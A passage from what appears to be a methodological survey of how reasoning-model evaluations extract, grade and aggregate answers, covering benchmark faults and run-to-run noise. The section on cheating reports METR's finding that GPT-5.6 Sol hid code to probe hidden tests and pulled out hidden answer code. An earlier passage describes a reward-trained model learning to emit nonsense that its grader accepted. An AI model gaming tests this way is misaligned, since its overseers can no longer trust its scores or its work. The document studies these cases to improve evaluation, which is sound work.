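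A higher score doesn't prove that the extraction is better, so the human check matters more. Jo and colleagues took 300 responses, from three of the models, where regeneration and the rule disagreed, and labelled by hand the answer that each trace actually gave. Regeneration matched the human label far more often than the rule did. But they left out cases where the model gave no definite answer or gave several, which is where the model is most likely to make up an answer when asked a second time. A similar check on GSM8K found regeneration correct in 16.3% of the disagreements, the rule correct in 6.1%, and neither correct in more than three-quarters.

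The second request might measure a different system from the one that produced the trace, because the model could use it to solve the question afresh. Jo and colleagues tested something close to this by giving the traces to other models for the final step. Given Qwen3-32B's traces, a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters scored 86.9%, compared with 87.1% for Qwen3-32B itself. A model that small is unlikely to know so many of the answers, so it probably read most of them from the traces.

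The weaker model's traces support the objection more strongly. R1-Llama-8B scored 68.8% when it regenerated its own answers, but Qwen3-8B scored 72.5% from the same traces, so the second model seems to have contributed some answers of its own. Jo and colleagues recommend using the same model for both steps, which keeps another model's knowledge out of the label. But the original model can still fill gaps in its own trace, since Qwen3-32B answers 78.4% of MMLU questions correctly without any reasoning.

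Regeneration also gives an answer for attempts that ran out of tokens, so part of its gain comes from counting unfinished answers differently. Qwen3-32B left so few responses unfinished that getting all of them right would add only 1.8 points to the best rule's score, so at least 3.2 points of its 5.0-point gain came from finished responses. For each of the other four models, getting every unfinished response right would add more points than regeneration did, so their scores alone can't show that regeneration extracts answers from finished responses any better than the best rule.

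Whether the second request belongs in the evaluation depends on what the label is for. If the product also asks the model to restate its answer, for example to fill in a form, the request is part of the system. If users read the response directly, a regenerated answer should count only when the response contains it. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the regenerated answer can differ from the one in the response. When users read the response directly, it is better to use regeneration to find labels worth checking than to replace them.

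### When a lenient rule creates right answers

Making the extraction rules as forgiving as possible to avoid false failures can also go wrong, as *Turkish MMLU Pro* (Bayram, 2026) shows. Bayram tested 25 open models on 100 Turkish exam questions with ten options each, asked for a single letter, and scored the responses in two ways.

His strict scorer deletes everything up to the last end-of-reasoning marker and removes any box around the answer. It then accepts a valid letter in one of several forms, the exact text of an option, or a letter and text that agree. It counts anything else as unparseable and incorrect. An older, lenient scorer tried several ways of finding a letter. If none worked, it used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to choose the option closest to the response.

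For the 22 models that gave usable answers and showed no sign of reasoning, the lenient scorer gave results 2 to 13 points higher than the strict scorer, with an average difference of 5.6. Bayram inspected the old code and found that a wrong letter could go on to the embedding step, which could then pick the correct option. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's score rose from 40% to 49% even though it gave a readable answer to all 100 questions, so the increase did not come from recovering missing answers.

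These models answered with single letters, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about long reasoning traces, but the same coding mistake could occur in any evaluation. The simplest protection is to finish extracting the answer before comparing it with the reference, so that the software can't retry extraction only when the first result is wrong.

### Comparing extractors with human readers

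Molfese, Moroni and colleagues compared extraction methods with human judgement in *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025). They used four kinds of prompt to test eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. Four people then read a sample of 1,000 responses and recorded which valid answer, if any, each response gave.

The table shows agreement with the human readers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A score of 100 is perfect agreement. xFinder is a language model trained to extract answers, and the table uses its 8-billion-parameter version.

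| Prompt | Regular expressions | xFinder | Between human readers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Question only | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Asks for reasoning first | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Requires a fixed answer format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Includes worked examples | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

Both methods were least reliable when the model reasoned before answering, although people still agreed almost perfectly about what the responses said. The responses were at most 512 tokens long, and none of the eight models was a dedicated reasoning model, so extraction from much longer traces could well be harder.

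When xFinder disagreed with the readers, it had usually extracted an answer from a response that they judged to have no valid one. Molfese and colleagues found two common patterns. In the first, the reasoning supports one option but the response ends with another, such as "B. Africa" after an explanation that most Venus figurines come from Europe. In the second, the response lists several options as correct. They built 1,000 test cases of each kind, and xFinder correctly labelled only 1.9% of the first and 10.9% of the second as having no valid answer.

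The first figure is less serious than it looks. A response that ends with "B. Africa" gives the reader a wrong answer, whatever its reasoning, and many evaluators would accept B as the extracted answer. The second figure is harder to excuse, because an extractor that chooses among several declared answers can give a model credit for an answer that its response never presented as final.

Molfese and colleagues also gave xFinder ambiguous responses that didn't choose any option, to see whether it would solve the question itself. On MMLU-Redux, the 8-billion-parameter version returned an option for up to 58.9% of them. With the wording that produced this rate, 68.2% of the options it returned were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A smaller version returned an option up to 96.9% of the time, but was right only about as often as chance. A model can therefore be credited with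 a correct answer it never gave, because the larger extractor solved the question or the smaller one guessed correctly.

Such cases are uncommon in ordinary samples, where hand checks found model-based extractors right 95% to 99% of the time in *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) and 98% to 99% in *LogicSkills* (2026). In the one clear extraction error in *LogicSkills*, the extractor missed a revision partway through a response.

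### Demanding a format or leaving the model free

Molfese and colleagues found that requiring a fixed format made regular expressions almost as good as human readers at extracting answers. But this requirement can make the model's answers worse.

The extraction method can hide the accuracy lost by requiring a fixed format. When scored with regular expressions, the eight models averaged 57.6% on MMLU-Redux when asked to reason first and 57.7% with a fixed format, so reasoning first seemed not to help. When the same responses were scored with xFinder, the averages were 60.3% and 58.0%. Regular expressions had missed 8.2% of the answers that followed reasoning but only 0.6% of those in the fixed format. The benefit of free reasoning was larger on science and mathematics questions, where the xFinder scores were 47.2% with free reasoning and 43.6% with the fixed format, and absent in the humanities.

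*The Format Tax* (2026) found that requiring structured output, such as a set of labelled fields, lowered the reasoning performance of every open-weight model it tested, while recent closed models were mostly unaffected. Nearly all of the loss came from the formatting instruction in the prompt, and software that forced each token to fit the format added little. Models recovered most of the loss when they reasoned freely and reformatted the answer in a second pass, or when they used extended thinking before giving the formatted answer. Reasoning models normally think before they answer, so they should be less affected.

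*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) disputes that closed models are immune to format effects. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 percentage points on AIME problems when it had to use a structured format, and argues that earlier tests were too easy to reveal the effect. Its comparison prompt asked for the same information in ordinary prose, so longer or more detailed instructions can't explain the difference. But a drop of that size would amount to one or two questions on a single year's 30 AIME problems. The paper also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

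For most evaluations, a sensible compromise is to let the model reason in any format and ask for one simple marker on the final answer. Fully structured output is better requested separately, in a second request, as Northen and Wang did, but the objections to Answer Regeneration also apply to that request.

### Showing the model the options

Multiple-choice questions make extraction easier because the software only has to find a letter, but they also change what the model has to do. When *AusClinBench* added lists of options to nine questions, most of the recorded reasoning failures on them disappeared. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) studied the effect across 27 models and 15 benchmarks in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*.

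In one comparison, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher in accuracy when they saw the answer options before reasoning than when they saw only the question and wrote a free answer. The gap was even larger for reasoning models. The same model can therefore be counted as failing a question in one version of a benchmark and solving it in the other, even though the reference answer is the same.

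Some of the gap comes from guessing. If a model solves a fraction *F* of the questions without options and guesses among *k* options on the rest, it should score *F* + (1 − *F*)/*k*. Raman and colleagues define exploitation as the accuracy above that level:

*E* = *M* − [*F* + (1 − *F*)/*k*],

where *M* is the accuracy with the options shown. With four options, a model that solves half the questions unaided would reach 62.5% by guessing, so a score of 90% means that *E* is 27.5 points. Nearly every model in the study scored above the guessing level.

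Grading could explain some of the rest, since code that checks free answers rejects some correct ones. To address this, Raman and colleagues had the model reason without the options, then showed it the options and made it choose immediately. They counted a question as solved if either the free answer or the later choice was correct, and corrected for how well the model did when given only the options. All but one of the models they tested this way still did better when they could see the options while reasoning.

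When reasoning models get a question right with options but wrong without them, they don't seem to do so mainly by picking the option nearest to an answer they have already worked out. That accounted for only about 23% of such questions. The presence of the right option does matter, since accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points for most reasoning models when Raman and colleagues sometimes replaced it with "No other option is correct". Using more and harder wrong options, as in MMLU-Pro, did not reliably stop models from exploiting the options.

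Models that answer from the options sometimes use knowledge and inference rather than shallow clues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models on the options alone, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC's school science questions. Some traces relied on superficial features, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts about the options or tried to work out the missing question. Among traces that tried to reconstruct the question, the guess matched the original in 83% of cases on ARC when the model answered correctly and 9% when it didn't. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question doesn't necessarily mean that the model or the benchmark is flawed.

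Although reconstructing a question takes skill, someone who wants to know whether a model can answer users' questions needs labels based on free-form answers, because users rarely supply a list of options that includes the right answer. Raman and colleagues cite an analysis of shared ChatGPT conversations in which only 7.2% of tasks resembled multiple choice. Showing options also makes failures harder to interpret. According to the conference summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about the mistake it made.

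### A procedure for extraction

An evaluator can catch most of these problems without reading every response:

1. **Store the raw text.** Keep the trace and the final response separately, along with the prompt and the reason generation stopped. A better extraction rule can then correct old labels without another run of the model.
2. **Run two different extractors.** One can be a strict rule that reads only the text after the trace, and the other a language model or Answer Regeneration. Neither should have access to the reference answer. Northen and Wang tag every item with the method that produced its answer, which makes it possible to see later whether one model depended on the fallback more than another.
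3. **Read the disagreements.** Compare the extracted answers before grading them, since A and C may both be wrong and would give the same failure label. If one extractor returns an answer and the other returns nothing, check whether the response really contains that answer.
4. **Record "no answer extracted" separately from "wrong".** *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) uses four categories: correct, wrong answer, extraction failure, and hard failure for requests that crash, time out or return nothing. It counts the last three as incorrect when it calculates accuracy, but a reader can still tell them apart.

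The separate record matters most when a model rarely produces a readable answer. One of Bayram's 25 models, a classifier built to screen content, gave no valid answers, and he left it unranked instead of scoring it zero. Another gave a readable answer to only 28 of the 100 questions and got 8 right. Its score of 8% counts the other 72 questions as failures, although the strict scorer found no answer to grade on them.

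## Grading the extracted answer

Once the software has extracted an answer, a grader decides whether it is right. For a multiple-choice question, the grader only has to compare two letters. Formulas and computer programs are harder to grade because there are many ways to write the same right answer.

### Four kinds of grader

Exact matching compares the answer with the reference character by character, usually after standardizing both, for example by removing spaces and converting capitals to lowercase. A symbolic checker converts both to mathematical expressions and tests whether they are equal, so 1/2 matches 0.5. A model-based grader is a language model that takes the answer, the reference, and often the question, and judges whether the answer is correct. For code, evaluators normally run the program on a test suite and count it as correct only if every test passes.

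| Grader | A right answer it can reject | A wrong answer it can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24, where the reference uses the symbol for "choose 4 from *n*" | "5 mW" (milliwatts) for "5 MW" (megawatts), if the software ignores capitals |
| Symbolic checker | 45°, where the reference has π/4 | "10 m" for "10 cm", if the software drops units |
| Model-based grader | ⌈*n*(*n* + 1)/3⌉, where the reference writes the same quantity as a sum | A meaningless string of characters |
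| Test suite | A working fix that lacks a function name the tests happen to use | A fix that works only in the cases the tests cover |

The milliwatt example is invented, but the rejected formula and angle come from a study of mathematics graders, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The error with units could arise in Math Verify, a symbolic checker from the AI company Hugging Face, because its documentation lists a conversion of "10 cm" to 10. That conversion helps when the model writes the unit and the reference leaves it out, but it also removes the evidence that a unit is wrong.

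### Rule-based graders mostly reject right answers

Exact matching and symbolic checking are both rule-based. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based graders on answers to 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o's judgement as the standard after finding that it agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 examples (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

Precision is the share of a grader's accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the grader accepts. All three graders had a precision of about 99% or more on the mathematics datasets, so very few of the answers they accepted were wrong. Their recall was lower, especially on a set of general science questions covering subjects such as physics and finance.

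| Grader | Recall on the four mathematics datasets | Recall on general science |
|---|---:|---:|
| verl, which mainly compares strings | 78–92% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math, which can interpret formulas | 86–95% | 58% |
| Math-Verify, Hugging Face's checker | 88–95% | 47% |

These figures are for answers from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The paper's headline figure, that rule-based graders miss 14% of right answers on average, matches only the verl grader. Math-Verify misses 7% by the same calculation.

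Even a 7% miss rate can spoil a set of failure labels. Let *a* be the share of attempts with a right answer and *r* the grader's recall. If the grader never accepts a wrong answer, the share of failure labels that are false failures is

*a*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *ar*).

If a grader's recall is 93%, false failures make up about 7% of the failure labels for a model that is right half the time, 22% for one that is right 80% of the time, and 57% for one that is right 95% of the time. A better model produces fewer true failures, so grading errors make up a larger share of the failure labels. This share may grow even faster in practice, because Huang and colleagues found that recall also falls as models get stronger. They attribute the drop to harder questions, which only strong models solve and whose answers are more complicated to compare.

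Better rules help. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes using Math-Verify to re-evaluate all 3,751 models ever submitted to the company's public leaderboard, because the earlier grading of mathematics was broken. But *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on training a reasoning model, warns that Math-Verify can still go wrong on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. The report also found that parsing the reference answer can change its mathematical meaning. Evaluators should therefore check how the software interprets the references as well as the model's answers, for example by submitting each reference as if it were a model's answer and seeing whether it passes.

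### Model-based graders make both kinds of error

A language model can identify 45° and π/4 as the same angle, so it can accept many correct answers that rules reject. Huang and colleagues recommend running a rule-based grader first and giving a model only the answers that the rules reject. On the hardest of their mathematics datasets, they combined Math-Verify with general-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for grading. The share of correct answers missed fell from 12.3% to 2.4%, while precision fell from 98.8% to 98.0%. The model can overturn only rejections, so it reduces false failures but may also accept some wrong answers.

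That risk depends on which model does the grading. Huang and colleagues also gave graders 13 kinds of nonsense or manipulative answers. General-verifier, which had done so well on ordinary answers, accepted 28.5% of one kind. The general-purpose model Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% on average, while the same-size version specialised for mathematics accepted 12.0%. The two graders that gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning were fooled least often.

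In one of the paper's experiments, a model trained with a grader's verdicts as its reward learned to produce single symbols and meaningless text, which the grader accepted. Models rarely answer mathematics questions with nonsense unless they have been rewarded for it, so evaluators should avoid grading a model with the grader that supplied its training rewards.

Model-based graders also reject right answers on difficult questions. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had five leading models answer 4,181 olympiad-level problems and graded every answer with both Omni-Judge, which was built for this benchmark, and GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro came first when GPT-5 mini graded the answers but not when Omni-Judge did. The two graders disagreed more on harder problems, and on the hardest group their scores for one model differed by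 12 percentage points.

The two graders gave GPT-5 nearly the same overall score but labeled 338 of its answers (8%) differently. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and set aside those where the problem or its reference was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, mostly because it misjudged whether two expressions were equivalent. Since the overall scores were so close, Omni-Judge must have accepted about as many wrong answers as it rejected right ones.

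The mathematicians reviewed only the answers on which the two graders disagreed, so they could not catch cases where both graders made the same mistake. Their result is strong evidence against Omni-Judge on this benchmark, but it doesn't give an error rate for GPT-5 mini.

How much mathematical skill a grader needs depends on the answers it checks. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared rule-based and model-based graders as sources of training rewards and found that a strong model-based grader matters most when answers are hard to verify. A rule is usually enough for whole-number answers, such as those to AIME problems.

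### Faulty references and tests

A grader can work correctly and still mislabel an answer if the reference answer or the test is wrong. Ballon and colleagues found a problem that asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The reference answer lists only (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a condition that describes every solution. GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because it was instructed to trust the reference, while the less reliable Omni-Judge marked it right.

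Some failures result from flawed questions. A mathematician reviewed all 4,428 problems in the original benchmark, Omni-MATH, and tagged 247 that could not be solved as written or could not be graded against a reference answer. One problem is to find the perimeter of a figure that is missing from the dataset. GPT-5 responded with a request for the figure, which Omni-Judge marked as a failure because the reference answer was 23. Another problem is to make an estimate, with points awarded for closeness. GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points but was marked as a failure because it did not exactly match the reference.

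In 2026, OpenAI and the research organisation Epoch AI published checks of three benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, models change real software projects, and hidden tests check the changes. FrontierMath consists of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems.

| Benchmark | What the checkers examined | What they found | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (February) | 138 of 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs | Serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 | At least six software engineers per task, with a further team to confirm problems |
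| SWE-Bench Pro (July) | 286 of 731 public tasks, chosen by an automated filter | 200 broken tasks in one review, 249 in another | AI agents with a researcher making the final decision; separately, five engineers per task |
| FrontierMath (June) | The full set of 350 problems | Errors in 42%; 135 problems corrected and 12 removed | Epoch AI, by AI-assisted and human review |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) separates two main faults in the tests. In 35.5% of the tasks examined, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests imports a function, "get_annotation", that the task description never mentions, so a valid solution that doesn't define it crashes before the tests can check what the solution does. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One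 description covers a single problem with a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three problems. Models often fixed the one described and failed the tests for the other two.

These faults remained even though OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each candidate task to remove unfair ones.

A faulty test can also let a model succeed for the wrong reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A model that did not remember the parameter could write an equally good fix and fail.

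OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Besides overly strict tests and unclear instructions, the engineers often found tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete fixes could pass. This was the fault they chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review by AI agents.

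The pass rates confirm that models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, or about 587. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Deleting the broken tasks from a set of labels would therefore remove suspect successes as well as false failures.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. It promised a thorough human review before releasing new scores, and published the corrected version on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the changes affected 128 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers and 19 of the 50 in the hardest.

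Epoch AI called the errors small but critical in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and reported that every model's score rose while the ranking stayed similar. The higher scores suggest that the errors had mainly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. The similar ranking is reassuring for anyone who uses the benchmark to compare models, but not for anyone who trained a monitor on the old labels, since many of the questions the monitor learned to treat as hard may only have had a wrong reference answer.

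Both organisations had a stake in what they checked. OpenAI's own models compete on the two coding benchmarks, and it helped create SWE-bench Verified. It also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks results on that benchmark, labels it "Flawed", which gives some outside support to OpenAI's view.

If a correction changes only the reference answer, the evaluator can regrade the stored answers, but the model has to answer the question again if its wording changed.

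### Why an audit of failures can't give an error rate

OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it audited. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed, and a task with an unfair test is more likely to be in that group. The 82 faulty tasks it found are 16.4% of the full 500. That is a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362. The rate for the whole benchmark would be 20% if 5% of those were also faulty, and 38% if 30% were.

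An audit of failures also tends to miss tests that are too easy to pass, because these tests count wrong solutions as successes and so often keep their tasks out of the group that gets checked. The filter for the SWE-Bench Pro audit looked at the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts instead of selecting tasks by failure alone, which may partly explain why weak tests were a major category in that audit but not in the earlier one. Even so, the engineers reviewed only the 286 tasks it flagged, and the 34.1% figure for the whole benchmark is calculated as if the other 445 were sound.

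When time is limited and the aim is to correct failure labels, it makes sense to audit the failures, because all the false failures are among them. Estimating an error rate for the whole benchmark requires a random sample that includes tasks the models passed.

### Deciding whether cheating counts

An evaluator also has to decide which ways of passing a test count. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this doesn't mean that the model itself works for two hours.

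METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

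| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest corresponds to nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement of what the model can do.

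Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone who wants to give the model real work, since code that only fools the tests is useless. But it may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to complete the task without one. Discarding the attempts is less neutral than it looks, because it removed all the data for several long tasks. Those tasks matter most for estimating a long horizon, so the interval stretches to 11,400 hours. Counting cheating as success measures only how often the model can make the test software report a pass.

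The safest way to label failures is to record cheating as a separate category. Users can then combine the categories as they need, and anyone training a monitor can see whether it is learning to predict cheating or inability. The category will still contain errors, since METR can record only the cheating it detects. METR also suspects that the wording of the prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat. If so, part of the cheating rate is due to the evaluation setup.

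METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the 6s. It gets 1/4, which is right, but the same method would turn 12/24 into 1/4, which is wrong. A grader that checks only the final answer marks the first question correct.

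Grading only the extracted answer is good enough for many purposes. If the user needs only the answer, a lucky method does no harm when it works. Over a large and varied set of questions, a bad method will also produce wrong answers, which lower the average score. If the answer is hard to guess, such as a large whole number, a right answer is decent evidence that at least most of the work was sound.

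FrontierMath relies on this last argument. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and the grader checks only the returned value. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reports results for GPT-5.2 Pro, some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems comment on the model's solutions. Jay Pantone judged the solutions to his two problems valid, but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Ken Ono generally liked the solution to his problem, but found the written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Another mathematician thought models failed his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it.

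That same habit would earn full marks on any problem where the plausible assumption happens to be true, so a model's score on short-answer problems can overstate its ability to prove things. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, the author, who helped choose problems for competitions with numerical answers, also found it surprisingly hard to write problems in this format that demand as much creativity as proofs.

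Checking only the final answer makes little sense when the task is to produce a proof. Omni-MATH contains 115 such problems, with reference answers such as "Yes, proven". Ballon and colleagues show a case where GPT-5 correctly said the claim was true and gave a proof, but the grader marked it wrong because its final answer did not exactly match the reference. The same procedure could pass a worthless proof that ended with the right words. Someone has to read the proof, as mathematicians did in the test of research-level problems described in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The best system got six or seven out of ten, and readers also noticed many missing citations, which comparing final answers would not have revealed.

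Final answers are also weak evidence when they are easy to guess, as with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, or when the model may have memorised them. One Omni-MATH problem is to find the smallest positive integer that doesn't appear in any problem at a particular mathematics contest. Nobody could work this out without the contest papers, but GPT-5 gave the right number and was marked correct.

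The reasoning also matters if the labels will be used to train a monitor that reads traces. A trace that contains a serious mistake but reaches the correct answer by luck is labeled "solved", so the monitor learns to treat that mistake as harmless. This is appropriate if the monitor is meant to predict whether the final answer will be marked correct, but training one to find faulty reasoning requires labels for the individual steps.

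## Turning repeated runs into a label for each question

One run shows only how one attempt at each question went, even with a generous token limit, careful answer extraction and an accurate grader. To support a label for a question, the evaluator has to run the model on it several times and choose a rule for combining the results.

These rules all depend on the question's success rate, *p*. If *c* of *n* runs pass, the estimate of *p* is *c*/*n*, with a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a question with *p* = 0.5, the standard error is about 18 percentage points after 8 runs and 6 after 64.

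The runs have to be independent. Eight runs that use the same random seed, the number that initializes the model's random sampling, may produce the same text eight times. More runs also can't correct a consistent error. If the reference answer is wrong, correct answers will be marked wrong every time, and extra runs will only make the false failure look more certain.

### Wrong once, usually or always

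Suppose an evaluator runs a model eight times on each question and considers three rules for labeling a question as failed. The table shows how likely each rule is to label a question as failed.

| Success rate *p* | Wrong in a single run | Wrong in at least 5 of 8 runs | Wrong in all 8 runs |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.04% | Almost 0% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 5.8% | 0.007% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 36.3% | 0.4% |
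| 0.3 | 70% | 80.6% | 5.8% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 99.5% | 43.0% |

Single-run labels are unreliable for individual questions but give the right failure rate on average. Counting a question as failed only when most runs are wrong works well for questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves, but poorly for those it solves about half the time. At *p* = 0.5, the chance of a question being labelled a failure is below 50% because a four-to-four tie counts as solved. An odd number of runs avoids ties.

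Requiring every run to be wrong picks out questions with a very low success rate, but the result depends heavily on the number of runs. If a model's success rate on a question is *p* = 0.1, it gets all eight runs wrong 43% of the time and all sixteen wrong only 18.5% of the time. Two teams could therefore test the same model under the same setup and publish very different lists of "unsolved" questions because one ran it more often.

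### How often two runs disagree

Two independent runs disagree on a question if one succeeds and the other fails. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, the two possible orders each have probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the chance of disagreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 50% at *p* = 0.5 and 18% at *p* = 0.1 or 0.9. The average of this chance over all questions is the expected share of labels that will differ between two runs of the same setup.

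*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a way to estimate that share from the model's accuracy alone. Wang found that success rates across questions roughly follow a particular Beta distribution, a curve that here puts most questions near 0 or 1. If a model's accuracy is *a*, this distribution implies that two runs will disagree on a share *a*(1 − *a*) of the questions. For the invented setup A, which scores 62%, that is about 236 of the 1,000 questions, even though both runs would score close to 62%.

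This is only a rough guide. At the same accuracy, no labels would change if every question had a success rate of exactly 0 or 1, and 47% would change if every question had a success rate of 0.62. Wang also fitted the curve to combined results from models of similar accuracy, and a single model may behave differently. Running the same setup twice directly measures how many labels change.

*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) counted the questions that cause most of the disagreement between runs. It used 64 runs on AIME 2024 and 16 on MATH-500, and called a question uncertain if its measured success rate was at least 0.2 and below 0.8. On AIME, 12 of the 30 questions (40%) were uncertain, compared with 7.2% of the 500 in MATH-500. An uncertain question has at least a 32% chance of getting different labels in two runs, so the 12 AIME questions alone should produce at least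 about four changed labels.

An evaluator needs this baseline before attributing changed labels to a new setup. If 25% of labels change after a switch to a new prompt, but 23% change when the evaluator reruns the old one, most of those changes would probably have happened without the switch.

### Seeds, temperature and small benchmarks

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* measured how much scores vary between runs. It tested nine open models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 (40 problems from another school competition) and MATH-500. The tests used 20 random seeds and a limit of 32,768 tokens. One question is worth 3.3 percentage points on AIME 2024 and 2.5 on AMC 2023, so a few lucky attempts can noticeably change a score.

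The paper reports a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points. 15 points can't be right for AIME, because independent attempts at 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above about 9 points. That figure is probably the gap between the best and worst seeds. The paper's results table gives AIME standard deviations of 4.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 6.3 for the 7-billion-parameter version. On MATH-500, both are 0.3.

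Even with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, two single runs of that model would differ by more than 6.8 points about a third of the time. Most of the gains that researchers had reported from further training of the smaller model were within this noise. The OpenRS models, for example, were reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the paper found no statistically significant improvement in its retests.

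Temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, changes the success rates themselves as well as the noise around them. When the paper varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and averaged over seeds, accuracy still changed by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results. Changing top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens, changed accuracy by up to 8 points. The paper recommends tuning both settings for each model. This makes comparisons between models fair, but someone who wants labels for a deployed system should use that system's settings.

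Results also differed between five computing clusters, by up to 8 points for an OpenRS model and 6 for the larger R1-distilled model on AIME 2024. These figures probably overstate the effect of hardware. If each cluster's score is an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 6 points, chance alone will separate the best and worst of five clusters by 4 or 5 points.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* recommends at least ten seeds for small benchmarks. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* tested how stable averages over repeated runs are by repeating the whole procedure four times with DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model. With four runs per average, the highest and lowest AIME 2024 averages differed by 6.7 points. The gap fell to 4.0 points with 16 runs and 0.8 with 64. On AIME 2025, however, averages of 32 runs still differed by 7.5 points. Sampling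 noise of the size measured in *A Sober Look* could hardly produce that gap, so something else may have differed between the four repetitions.

Later work found similar instability outside school mathematics. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models and 10 reasoning strategies, such as searching through several partial solutions, 30 times each on six tasks, including coding and science. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the best strategy beat its closest competitor in only 77% of head-to-head runs. For the best model, the figure was 88%.

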